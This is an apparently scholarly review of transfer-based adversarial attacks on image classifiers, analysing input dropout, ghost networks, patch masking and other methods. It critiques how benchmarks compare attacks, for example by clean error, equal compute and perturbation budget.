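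*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) offers a different explanation, and argues that dropout inside the network weakens interactions, which are effects that appear only when several parts of the perturbation are present together. The same reasoning applies to input dropout. If each value is dropped with probability γ, an effect that depends on k particular values survives with probability (1 − γ)ᵏ. At γ = 0.1, that is 90% for one value and 35% for ten. An attack under dropout therefore gains more from changes that work on their own. This would improve transfer if complex combinations of pixels are more specific to the surrogate than single changes are.

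### Five dropout rates at once

IDEI-FGSM, the extended version, masks the image at five rates in every step: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The surrogate computes logits for each copy, and the attack averages them with equal weights:

l̄ = ⅕·[ l(m₁ ⊙ x) + l(m₂ ⊙ x) + l(m₃ ⊙ x) + l(m₄ ⊙ x) + l(m₅ ⊙ x) ].

It then computes a single cross-entropy loss from l̄ and takes its gradient. The copy at rate 0 is always complete, so every value appears in at least one copy at each step. On average, a value appears in four of the five copies.

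Averaging the logits before computing the loss gives all five copies the same weight. If the attack averaged the five losses instead, the copies that already fool the surrogate would dominate the gradient, because the gradient of cross-entropy is small while the surrogate gives the true class a high probability and large once that probability has fallen. The dominant copies would mostly be the complete one and the lightly masked ones, since dropout weakens the perturbation.

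The price is five gradient computations per step. Over 50 steps, that makes 250 per image, compared with ten for the DI-TI-MI baseline.

### Choosing the rate

Training an attack on masked images makes sense only if classifiers can still recognise them. Xie and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 clean images with the four ordinary networks and the three adversarially trained Inception-type networks. Accuracy and average loss stayed almost the same up to γ = 0.5. That tolerance is surprisingly high, though the contest images probably favour ImageNet classifiers.

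The method needs stability on clean images, but the same pixel deletions must also change the gradient on adversarial images, or dropout would add nothing to the attack.

To find the best rate, the group ran DI-TI-MI with input dropout on Inception-v3 for 50 steps of size 1.6 and varied γ from 0 to 0.9. Rates up to 0.2 improved success on undefended targets, and rates up to 0.5 improved it on the three adversarially trained targets. A rate of 0.1 was about best for both kinds of target. For the three denoising models, which remove noise internally, the best rate was 0.4 or 0.5. The clean images stayed recognisable at γ = 0.5, but dropout stopped helping against undefended targets well below that, so recognisability is probably not what limits the rate. Xie and colleagues suggest that heavy dropout deletes too much of the perturbation.

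They chose γ = 0.1 for the single-rate attack. They tuned it, like the step size and the number of steps, on the models they later reported on.

In long runs, DI-TI-MI alone eventually becomes less successful against the adversarially trained models. With dropout, its success rate was 15.5 points higher after 200 steps than after ten. This is the paper's best evidence that dropout does something extra steps alone cannot.

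### The reported gains

The main experiment uses each of the four ordinary networks as the surrogate in turn. The six targets are the other three ordinary networks and the three adversarially trained ones. These are the average success rates over the six:

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | DI | Input dropout alone | DI-TI-MI | DI-TI-MI with dropout | DI-TI-MI with five rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 16.9% | 28.3% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 68.5% | 74.0% |
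| Inception-v4 | 21.2% | 32.6% | 36.7% | 55.6% | 70.3% | 77.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 23.9% | 40.7% | 41.7% | 63.3% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.2% | 37.6% | 33.2% | 61.8% | 73.4% | 82.6% |
| Steps | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Gradients per image | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 250 |

Averaged over the four surrogates, dropout raises the success rate of I-FGSM by 15.6 points and that of DI-TI-MI by 15.4 points. Using five dropout rates adds another 6.0 points and improves 23 of the 24 surrogate-target pairs. The exception is transfer from Inception-ResNet-v2 to Inception-v4, where success falls from 86.3% to 81.6%.

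By itself, input dropout was hardly better than random resizing (DI). It averaged 35.6% overall, compared with 34.8% for DI, and needed five times as many gradients. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, dropout did clearly worse on the three undefended targets, fooling them 47.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for DI. The two were about level on the defended targets.

### How much of the gain belongs to dropout

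The last two rows of the table don't isolate the effect of dropout, because the new attacks also took five times as many steps. The 15.4 points are the joint effect of dropout and a longer run.

For undefended targets, the effect of dropout can be roughly separated from that of the extra steps. With adversarial examples made on Inception-v3, the average success rate rises from 58.3% for the ten-step DI-TI-MI to 72.6% for the 50-step version with dropout, a gain of 14.3 points. The extra steps alone gained DI-TI-MI 6.9 points on these targets, averaged over ten step sizes, and probably more at the step size of 1.6 used here. Dropout therefore accounts for at most about 7.4 points, roughly half of the gain.

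On the adversarially trained targets, success rises by 17.5 points, from 46.9% after ten steps without dropout to 64.4% after 50 steps with it. The 15.5-point rise between ten and 200 steps gives a rough lower bound on success with dropout after ten steps, assuming that it applies to a step size of 1.6. If the attack with dropout did at least as well after 200 steps as after 50, it must have reached at least 48.9% after ten, 2.0 points above the ten-step attack without dropout. The true figure could be much higher, but if success levelled off by step 50, dropout helps very little in a short run and becomes useful only in a long one.

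The sweep over dropout rates separates the effect of dropout from that of extra steps, because its run at γ = 0 is DI-TI-MI with 50 steps and no dropout. According to Xie and colleagues, a rate of 0.1 beat that run on both the undefended and the adversarially trained targets, so dropout probably has some effect of its own. But they don't give the size of the difference in the text, and their main tables use the ten-step baseline.

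The results with several surrogates give a reason to doubt that the effect is large. All four ordinary networks served as surrogates together, and the averages below are over three targets each:

| Attack | Adversarially trained targets | Denoising targets |
|---|---|---|
| DI-TI-MI | 78.1% | 5.4% |
| DI-TI-MI with dropout | 95.3% | 10.6% |
| DI-TI-MI with five rates | 96.2% | 10.3% |
| DI-TI-PI | 87.3% | 10.9% |
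| DI-TI-PI with dropout | 87.4% | 12.3% |

Dropout and a longer run add 17.2 points to the combination with momentum, but only 0.1 to the one with the patch-wise attack, PI. If the gain came mainly from the dropout masks, it should have appeared in both. The difference is easier to explain if most of the gain came from the extra steps, because PI's enlarged first step already takes every pixel to its limit and leaves a longer run no room to enlarge the perturbation. Alternatively, PI may already make the perturbation depend less on single values by spreading its excess over neighbouring pixels. Dropout would then add little to PI even if it helps other attacks.

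White-box success rates support the same conclusion, but only weakly because they are so close to 100%. A method that only prevents overfitting usually lowers success on the surrogate, as DI did when its transformation probability rose. Here, success on the surrogate rose for all four networks, for instance from 97.0% to 99.6% on Inception-ResNet-v2, as it would with more steps.

Separating the effects takes five runs on the same images, of which the main tables contain the first, third and fifth:

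| Run | Steps | Gradients per image | Effect measured against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI-TI-MI | 10 | 10 | |
| DI-TI-MI | 50 | 50 | Extra steps |
| With one mask at γ = 0.1 | 50 | 50 | Dropout |
| With five masks, all at γ = 0.1 | 50 | 250 | More masks per step |
| With five masks at five rates | 50 | 250 | Different rates |

Xie and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at an ICML workshop, and workshop papers often have fewer controls than full conference papers. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues does not list input dropout among its input transformations, so it provides no independent check.

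### What the 96.2% covers

The abstract reports that the best attack succeeded 96.2% of the time on defended models, but that figure is the average for only the three Inception-type networks with adversarial training. The same attack succeeded 10.3% of the time on the three denoising models, which Xie and colleagues also class as defences. The average over all six models is about 53%.

Some of that 10.3% may also be clean error, meaning images that the models misclassify without an attack. DI-TI-MI scored between 4.3% and 6.3% on the denoising models. An attack seldom corrects an image that the model already had wrong, so the clean error is unlikely to be much higher than those figures. It could therefore account for up to half of the successes.

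The fixed dropout rate of γ = 0.1 probably weakened the attack here, because γ = 0.4 or 0.5 worked best for these models in the single-surrogate sweep. But even the strongest combination reached only 12.3%, and a better rate is unlikely to close the gap of more than 80 points between the two groups.

The five-rate attack also seems less worthwhile with several surrogates. It takes five times as much computation as the single-rate attack, but beats it by 0.9 points on the adversarially trained targets and does slightly worse on the denoising ones.

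### Dropout inside the network

Li and colleagues had applied dropout to the surrogate's internal layers three years earlier. Their method creates "ghost networks", altered copies of a trained model that need no training or storage. They insert dropout into every block of networks without skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged). The method does not require a network that already has dropout layers, although Xie and colleagues write that such methods do. Li and colleagues found that switching on a network's existing dropout layers did not help. Input dropout is still simpler, since it doesn't change the surrogate's code.

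Dropout reduces accuracy at far lower rates inside a network than at the input, where dropping half of all values barely affected it. Li and colleagues raised the internal dropout rate until classification accuracy had fallen by about 10%, which happened at 0.006 for Inception-v3 and 0.012 for Inception-v4. Errors accumulate because each block works on the damaged output of the block before it.

Their experiments include the control that the input-dropout paper lacks. All attacks below use momentum and ten steps of 1, with a budget of 8, on 5,000 images that all nine test networks classified correctly. The rates are averages over the networks other than the surrogate:

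| Model attacked at each step | Gradients per image | Made on Inception-v3 | Made on Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 10 | 13.7% | 18.4% |
| One ghost network, the same throughout | 10 | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| One new ghost network each step | 10 | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Ten ghost networks, the same throughout | 100 | 17.9% | 25.6% |
| Ten new ghost networks each step | 100 | 28.3% | 37.4% |

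A single fixed mask makes the attack much worse, because the attack then fits a damaged network. Drawing a new mask at each step gains about four points over attacking the original network, with the same amount of computation. This supports the basic idea of dropout in attacks, but the gain is much smaller than 15 points.

The ghost networks in the last three rows all have the same dropout rate, yet success rises by more than ten points when each step uses ten new masks instead of one. IDEI-FGSM may therefore do better with five dropout rates than with one because it has more masks, with the variety of rates adding little.

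When the surrogate is a residual network, the method multiplies each skip connection by a random factor close to 1. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), which introduced RAP, independently tested this version using targeted attacks made on ResNet-50, with DI-TI-MI as the baseline. Although DI-TI-MI already randomizes its inputs, adding ghost networks raised success from 62.8% to 80.7% on VGG-16 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception-v3.

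### Masking the perturbation

PatchOut drops parts of the perturbation and leaves the picture complete. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, designed it for transformers. With an image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, there are 196 patches. At each step, PatchOut keeps the perturbation in 130 random patches and computes the gradient of

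J(x + M ⊙ δ, y),

where δ is the perturbation and M is the mask. In the other 66 patches, the surrogate receives the clean image instead of mid-grey.

The second-order expansion behind the flatness argument is much more believable when part of the perturbation is deleted, because this moves a pixel by at most 16, while input dropout can move it by 127.5. The penalty then depends on δ² instead of x² and treats bright, dark and grey areas alike. It also includes the curvature between pairs of pixels in the same patch, because the pixels of a patch disappear together.

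Wei and colleagues measured PatchOut's effect without changing the number of steps. All attacks took ten steps of 1.6 on the transformer ViT-B/16:

| Attack | Other transformers | Ordinary convolutional networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.0% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| With PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| With a reward for larger perturbations | 37.8% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
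| With both | 48.8% | 24.6% | 14.7% |

PatchOut gains 8.0 points on transformers by itself and 11.0 when the loss also rewards larger perturbations. Adding this reward helps more on convolutional networks, where the gain rises from 1.9 points to 8.0. One likely reason is that a dropped patch has no loss gradient and would otherwise stay unchanged for that step, while the size reward keeps pushing it in the direction it has already moved. Momentum does the same for dropped values in DI-TI-MI. Masking seems to work best when the masked parts can keep changing.

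Wei and colleagues tried seven patch counts between 10 and 196, and 130 worked best. With very few patches, ten steps are not enough to build a strong perturbation. In a separate experiment, they added up many perturbations, each made on only ten random patches, and the sum transferred better than perturbations made on the whole image.

### Learned masks and blocks

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests several other ways to mask an image, all with momentum and ten steps. Learnable Patch-wise Mask (LPM) searches for a mask that removes regions that the surrogate relies on but other models may not. It does this with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate masks and selects among them. MaskBlock divides the image into blocks, hides diagonal blocks one at a time and accumulates the gradients.

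Two other attacks use masks to identify which internal features to target. Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) computes gradients at an intermediate layer for several randomly masked copies of the image, averages them to find the features that matter for the correct class, and then suppresses those features. Random Patch Attack (RPA) does the same with masked patches of various sizes.

These averages leave out ResNet-50, the surrogate:

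| Attack | Seven undefended targets | Five defences |
|---|---|---|
| MI, without masks | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| LPM | 36.7% | 32.1% |
| MaskBlock | 39.9% | 32.8% |
| FIA | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Ghost Networks | 42.6% | 34.5% |
| RPA | 65.3% | 46.2% |
| DI, without masks | 50.9% | 38.1% |

The Ghost Networks examples probably came from ResNet-50 alone, although Wang and colleagues list the method with attacks on four surrogates. VGG-16 would have been one of the four, but Ghost Networks fooled it only 77.4% of the time, while the other methods in that group that attacked all four networks did so at least 95% of the time. Ghost Networks beat MI on every target except Swin, where it scored 9.9% to MI's 28.1%.

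On undefended targets, hiding parts of the image adds 2.4 points to MI with LPM and 5.6 with MaskBlock, while DI adds 16.6 with a much simpler transformation. Neither LPM nor MaskBlock drops scattered single pixels, so they are imperfect proxies for input dropout. But their small gains at ten steps agree with the ghost-network results and with the rough estimate above that a large part of the reported improvement came from the longer run.

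RPA is the exception, at 65.3%. It differs from FIA mainly in the shape of its masks, and it does 26 points better on undefended targets. A missing patch can hide a whole ear or wheel, while scattered missing pixels leave every part of an object visible and so reveal little about which parts a classifier needs. If this explains the gap, input dropout may also be using the less informative kind of mask, which would be easy to test by dropping patches instead of single values.

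## Comparing attacks fairly, and how they rank

Comparing patch dropout with pixel dropout would require the same controls as any other comparison of attacks. The experimenter has to settle, roughly in this order, the models, the images, the budget, the computation, the file format, the scoring and the visibility of the changes. Published tests have had errors in most of these, sometimes serious enough to reverse the ranking of two attacks.

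### Use several kinds of model

Many tests only transfer examples between convolutional networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tried twelve attacks on 18 targets: four convolutional networks, seven transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. Spiking networks have units that fire discrete pulses. The dynamic networks process a small version of the image first, then selected patches if confidence in the first prediction is low. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI fooled the convolutional DenseNet-121 85.4% of the time but the transformer ViT-B/16 only 7.1% of the time.

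The order of the attacks also depends on the target. LinBP and SGM both change how the surrogate computes its gradient: LinBP ignores some of the nonlinear steps, and SGM gives more weight to skip connections. LinBP did better than SGM on VGG-16 (91.5% against 85.4%) but worse on ViT-B/16 (9.5% against 13.4%). Changing the surrogate can also change the order. TI did better than PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, when examples were transferred from ResNet-50 to the smaller transformer ViT-S/16 (6.3% against 3.8%), but much worse when the surrogate was ViT-B/16 (39.8% against 57.6%).

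Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated transfer. Their strictest score counts an example only if it fools all 18 models, and the best attack, DI on ViT-B/16, achieved this for 5.56% of 5,000 images. That result is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that no single example transfers to all popular models. The score is stricter than most attackers need, since an attacker usually has one target. The gap between 85.4% and 7.1% is better evidence of the overestimate, because it directly shows how misleading a result on convolutional networks can be.

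The choice of surrogate matters almost as much. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built TA-Bench, a benchmark that uses each of ten models in turn as the surrogate. It reports the other nine models' accuracy under attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. With the strongest combination of methods they found, the targets kept 32.7% accuracy when the surrogate was the transformer ViT-B, 35.7% when it was ResNet-50 and 58.6% when it was Inception-v3. Inception-v3, on which Xie and colleagues tuned input dropout, was the weakest surrogate of the ten.

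A report should identify the exact weights it used, because even the architecture's name is not enough to reproduce a result. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share one architecture but differ in training, and an attack designed for transformers left the targets with 35.9%, 18.6% and 24.7% accuracy respectively. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a common source of pretrained models, now supplies ResNet weights that are more robust than its old ones. A reasonable minimum for a comparison is one convolutional and one transformer surrogate, several targets of each type, and a separate average for each type.

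### Account for images the target already gets wrong

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM scores 39.7% on the adversarially trained model, FGSM 40.0%, MI 40.6% and DI 41.4%. On VGG-16, the same four attacks range from 36.5% to 71.0%. Because the attacks differ so much in strength, their similar scores on the adversarially trained model suggest that most of the roughly 40% is unrelated to the attacks. It is most likely clean error, the share of unmodified images that the model misclassifies.

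Wang and colleagues do not report the clean accuracy of this model, so the explanation is an inference. Results for other models support it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, evaluated 23 transfer attacks and gave the clean accuracy of each target:

| Target | Clean error | PGD success | DI success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.9% |
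| Adversarially trained, with internal denoising | 18.6% | 18.6% | 19.5% |
| ViT, undefended | 5.3% | 21.2% | 36.9% |

On the two defended models, almost every "success" could be an image that the model already misclassified before the attack. Zhao and colleagues selected images that four ordinary networks classified correctly, but they did not use the defended models or ViT in the selection, so the set may still include images that those models get wrong without any attack.

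If an attack never corrects an image that the target had wrong, its success rate on the remaining images is

(s − e)/(1 − e),

where s is the printed success rate and e is the clean error. The lowest rate of any untargeted attack on Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained model is 38.4%, which is a plausible guess for e. I-FGSM's 39.7% then becomes 2.1%, and the 60.9% of OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, becomes 36.5%. The printed rates make OPS look about one and a half times as effective as I-FGSM on this model, when the real ratio may be closer to seventeen.

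The defence that votes over noisy copies has a similar floor, with rates between 26.2% and 28.8% for the same four attacks. If both floors are mostly clean error, they add about five points to every average in the benchmark. This barely affects the gaps between attacks, but it makes weak attacks look stronger than they are.

Targeted attacks provide a weaker check, because a clean error seldom falls in the attacker's chosen class. In the benchmark's targeted tests on the adversarially trained model, OPS reached 45.2%, while no other attack exceeded 0.3%. That is more than double the 19.7% OPS reached on undefended VGG-16. OPS also had far higher rates than the other attacks on the defence that takes a vote over noisy copies and on the two purifiers, NRP and diffusion purification. One possible explanation is that these entries count any wrong label as a success, and anyone citing them should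 rerun the test first.

The simplest remedy is to keep only images that every target classifies correctly, as Li, Guo and colleagues did, but adding a target later changes the image set. Another option is to filter separately for each target and report its clean error, but then rates on different targets come from slightly different images. Both methods favour easy images, so the rates measure the attack on images that models recognise well.

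### Test more than one budget

A ranking at one budget may not hold at another. CDA trains a network to generate perturbations instead of optimising each image separately. Zhao and colleagues compared it with DI at two budgets, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate for DI:

| Attack | Budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 16 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
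| CDA | 16 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% |
| DI | 8 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| CDA | 8 | 45.4% | 69.4% | 34.4% | 15.9% |

CDA is far ahead on the two harder targets at a budget of 16, but behind on all four targets at 8. A large budget can also hide differences between attacks. On the two easier targets, both attacks are so close to 100% at 16 that we can't tell which is better.

A larger perturbation budget does not always improve transfer, either. Yu and colleagues found that IR, which penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation, transferred better to convolutional networks at a budget of 16 than at 32. Reporting the main results at 16 and repeating the comparison at 8 would catch most such cases.

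### Match the number of gradients

Two attacks with ten steps each can require very different amounts of computation, since one may compute a single gradient per step and the other twenty. Variance tuning (VT), for example, computes gradients at random points around the current image at every step and uses them to correct the ordinary gradient. According to Li, Guo and colleagues, this takes 20 backward passes each time.

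Zhao and colleagues showed that giving attacks unequal numbers of image copies can reverse their ranking. On examples made on Inception-v3 and tested on ResNet-50, VT with 20 noisy copies of the image had a success rate of 68.6%, compared with 65.4% for DI with one resized copy. When DI also had 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.5%. They first reported in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022) that DI beats its successors when all use the same number of copies, and the 2025 version of *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* keeps the finding.

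These successors are TI, VT, SI (which averages gradients over copies of the image at several contrast levels) and Admix (which mixes in a little of another image). DI's lead over VT is sometimes small. When both attacks used five copies and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI scored 69.8% on Inception-v3 and VT scored 67.1%. On ViT, DI scored 36.9% and VT scored 35.9%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the ranking to input diversity, which they measure as the change each transformation makes to the surrogate's highest logit. This change is 0.23 for DI and only 0.0017 for TI, yet TI came close to DI on every undefended target in the main comparison. The measure may explain why DI ranks first, but it poorly predicts the size of the differences between attacks.

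Their TI also differs slightly from that of Wang and colleagues. Theirs shifts the image itself by up to two pixels, whereas the usual version smooths a single gradient with a kernel. Li, Guo and colleagues likewise found that shifting worked better than smoothing. This difference probably helps explain why TI does so well here but falls below MI on undefended targets in the 2026 benchmark.

TA-Bench also compares attacks at equal compute. Li, Guo and colleagues tested VT, IR and TAIG (which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the current one) against simple baselines. Each baseline used the same kind of altered copies and the same number of backward passes as the corresponding method, but left out its distinctive idea. All three baselines outperformed the corresponding methods. The methods' gains may therefore come mostly from averaging gradients over altered copies.

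For VT, the algebra makes this less surprising. Write g for the gradient at the current image and ḡ for the average gradient at the random points around it. Wang and colleagues define the correction as V = ḡ − g and add it to g, so the direction that enters the momentum is

g + V = g + (ḡ − g) = ḡ.

The ordinary gradient cancels, leaving an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image, much like the one Wu and colleagues proposed in 2018. In code that takes V from the previous step, the terms would cancel only nearly, not exactly, because consecutive images differ a little.

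Comparing against a weak baseline can be misleading even when computation is equal. NAA attacks the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's decision. Adding it to I-FGSM lowered the targets' average accuracy in TA-Bench from 91.6% to 72.7%, but adding it to the strongest combination of input transformations gave no improvement (42.4% to 42.6%).

This is why Li, Guo and colleagues want new methods tested on top of a strong combination. Zhao and colleagues, however, complain that papers too often compare a new method A plus an old method B with B alone, and never compare A with B. Both comparisons are useful, because the direct one shows whether the new method should replace the old one, and the combined one shows whether it adds anything to what attackers already have.

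The fairest comparison gives every attack the same number of backward passes per image and lets each use its own split between steps and copies. With 200 passes, an attack could run ten steps with 20 copies each or 50 steps with four. Requiring the same split for every attack would be unfair, since Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks level off within ten steps while the other iterative attacks need more. A plot of success against total backward passes shows both how well an attack works and how much computation it uses. The comparison should also report any extra training of the surrogate.

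### Save the images and keep the target's own preprocessing

Wang and colleagues note that several studies test the floating-point arrays an attack produces, although a real attacker usually has to submit an image file. An ordinary PNG stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 104.8 becomes 105 if the code rounds it and 104 if the code cuts off the fraction, as many conversions to 8-bit integers do.

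Cutting off fractions when saving an image can also push a change over the budget. If a clean value is 100 and the attack lowers it by the full 16, floating-point error may leave 83.99999 in memory instead of 84. The file then stores 83, a change of 17. Rounding to the nearest integer prevents this. JPEG compression can alter values by more, so it is safest to reload every saved image and check its largest difference from the clean image before testing.

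The target should then process the file as it would any other. Many classifiers resize an image and crop its centre before classifying it, and an attacker does not know these details. In TA-Bench, restoring each model's standard preprocessing raised the models' average accuracy on the same I-FGSM examples from 86.2% to 87.8%. The models had classified all the clean images correctly, so the attack's success rate fell from 13.8% to 12.2%, which means about one success in eight had depended on skipping the preprocessing.

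### Report the surrogate separately

Leaving the surrogates out of the benchmark's averages changes some comparisons considerably. The last column leaves out every model on which the attack made its examples:

| Attack | Printed average | Without surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| Four surrogates at once, untargeted | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| SU, targeted | 10.8% | 3.4% |
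| IDAA, targeted | 8.7% | 6.6% |

Excluding white-box targets from the averages widens FGSM's lead over I-FGSM from 2.6 points to 7.0. The average for the untargeted attack on four surrogates falls the most, because four of its thirteen models are white-box targets. IDAA also overtakes SU. SU, which optimises the perturbation on a random crop as well as on the whole image, always fools ResNet-50 into predicting the chosen class but rarely fools other models. IDAA, which mixes parts of adversarial images, succeeds on ResNet-50 only 34.3% of the time but transfers better.

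The surrogate can also affect a rate's denominator. Yu and colleagues use a fooling rate, Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. Images on which the attack fails to fool the surrogate are therefore excluded from the rate.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 66.3% of the IR examples that fooled it also fooled VGG-16, compared with 62.0% for MI. But IR fooled the surrogate on only 92.8% of the images, while MI did so on nearly all of them. Out of all images, IR fooled both models on 61.6% and MI on 61.9%, so IR's lead of more than four points disappears. This count leaves out any IR examples that may have fooled VGG-16 without fooling ResNet-50.

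Yu and colleagues selected images that their seven source models classified correctly, so the other eleven targets may misclassify some of these images even without an attack. The paper attributes the high attack success rates on spiking networks to weak robustness, but those rates may partly reflect such errors.

### Measure how visible the changes are

Zhao and colleagues used several metrics to compare how much different attacks change an image at the same budget of 16. In the table, the typical change is the square root of the average squared change, calculated from their signal-to-noise ratios. LPIPS compares the internal features a neural network computes for two images, and FID compares the features of whole collections of images. Higher values of both mean a greater difference from the clean images.

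| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 | Typical change | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 10.0 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| MI | 55.8% | 14.6 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| VT | 67.1% | 11.0 | 0.200 | 51.9 |
| DI | 69.8% | 10.2 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| CDA | 97.8% | 15.7 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |

MI changes the image almost 50% more than PGD does, even though MI ran for 10 steps and PGD for 50. Part of MI's gain may therefore come from a larger perturbation, as its inventors suspected. DI beats PGD by 26 points but typically changes the image barely more than PGD does, so its gain must come from a better perturbation direction.

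Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer and visibility tend to rise together, and nearly all of their 23 attacks are more visible than PGD by their measures. DI shows that this relationship is not strict and that no single measure of visibility is enough, because its LPIPS matches PGD's while its FID is about twice as high. FID uses features from an Inception network, so an attack that fools Inception-v3 will tend to raise it whether or not people see a difference.

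Ten graduate students also judged 3,000 pairs of images and rated those from trained generators such as CDA as the worst in quality. The students knew about adversarial examples, so an ordinary viewer might notice less, and the pairs came from only ten photographs. Even a small study is a useful check on the metrics, because visibility depends on what people see.

### How the leading attacks work

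In the 2026 benchmark, most of the leading attacks average gradients over many nearby or transformed versions of the image. They differ mainly in how they choose those versions.

PGN looks for a flat maximum by subtracting a penalty proportional to the length of the gradient, ‖∇J‖, from the loss. The gradient of this penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. PGN avoids them by computing an ordinary gradient at x and another a small distance h away, in the direction v = ∇J/‖∇J‖:

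∇‖∇J(x)‖ ≈ [ ∇J(x + h·v) − ∇J(x) ]/h.

This costs two gradients for every point at which the attack applies the penalty.

MEF, the attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, also looks for flat regions, but measures flatness by the average loss around the image and how much the losses there vary. Random sampling would estimate the average loss but could miss nearby points where the loss is low. MEF therefore moves its sampled points towards lower loss, then changes the image to raise the loss at those points. Moving the points this way would normally require extra gradient computations, so MEF reuses the gradient from the previous update and moves the points against it.

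Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, rearranges and rotates them, and averages the gradients over several such copies. This is meant to stop the perturbation from relying on where the surrogate has learned to find each part of an object. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) keeps the same basic scheme but changes the scale of local regions, and it also computes one gradient for each of its N views.

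L2T, described in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), chooses its transformations during the attack. At each step, it draws L sequences of K operations, such as a rotation followed by a change of scale, from a list. Each operation has a probability, and the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its operations. After updating the image, L2T adjusts these probabilities to favour operations that help the attack.

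OPS adds random perturbations to the current adversarial example, passes each result through several transformations, and averages all the gradients. The number of gradients therefore grows with the product of the number of perturbations and the number of transformations. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) builds a variant of OPS that computes Nₑ·Nₚ + 1 gradients per step, one for each combination of Nₑ perturbations and Nₚ transformations, plus one for the unaltered image. Ten of each would take 101 gradients per step and 1,010 over ten steps.

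The table includes DEM, an extension of DI that averages gradients over several copies resized by different factors. The second and third columns of rates leave out the surrogate, ResNet-50:

| Attack | Printed average | Seven undefended targets | Five defences | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 1 |
| DI | 49.6% | 50.9% | 38.1% | 1 |
| VT with momentum (VMI) | 52.7% | 54.6% | 40.8% | About 20 |
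| DEM | 68.1% | 76.4% | 50.2% | 1 per resized copy |
| PGN | 70.6% | 75.7% | 57.8% | 2 per point |
| BSR | 74.0% | 84.5% | 54.3% | 1 per shuffled copy |
| L2T | 76.4% | 85.5% | 59.2% | 1 per sequence, plus the cost of adjusting probabilities |
| MEF | 77.5% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 1 per sampled point |
| OPS | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 1 per pair of perturbation and transformation, plus 1 |

Wang and colleagues recommend that future work report how much computation an attack uses, but they leave this out of their tables. Their code contains the settings needed to turn the last column into exact counts.

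### The ranking at equal cost

The benchmark's results match those of Zhao and colleagues for DI and its early successors. DEM averages 68.1%, well ahead of SI at 47.9%, VMI at 52.7% and Admix at 56.6%. Seven of the fifteen attacks listed after DEM in the benchmark's table of input transformations have a lower average, even though many of them also use several copies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the inventors of some of these attacks never compared them with DEM.

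DEM also gives a rough idea of how much several copies can contribute. It scores 18.5 points higher than DI, and L2T scores 8.3 points higher than DEM. These differences don't cleanly separate the effect of copies from that of learning, because some of DEM's gain may come from its wider range of sizes and L2T may use more copies than DEM. They do suggest that comparing L2T with one-copy DI greatly overstates the value of learning which transformations to use.

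OPS is most likely to keep its lead if all the attacks use the same number of gradients, because it is 23.1 points ahead of DEM and 13.7 ahead of MEF. However, it could also be using the most gradients of the group. Giving DEM, BSR and MEF as many gradients as OPS would show how much of the lead remains.

The order just below OPS is less certain. MEF leads L2T by 1.1 points, but the success rates of randomised attacks had standard deviations of up to 1.3 points when Zhao and colleagues repeated their own experiments on 1,000 images at a time. BSR beats PGN by 8.8 points on undefended targets but trails it by 3.5 on defences. Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks from different categories, since an attacker can combine them. MEF and L2T, for example, change different parts of the update.

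This ranking doesn't include input dropout, and the most similar methods in it, MaskBlock and LPM, do only slightly better than MI. However, masking may be more useful when combined with other methods. The strongest combination tested in TA-Bench added uniform noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized the image, shifted it, and used a form of momentum. Adding SI to this combination raised the targets' accuracy from 42.4% to 43.1%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.1%, so both weakened the attack. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that too many transformations leave an image that no longer resembles the surrogate's training data.

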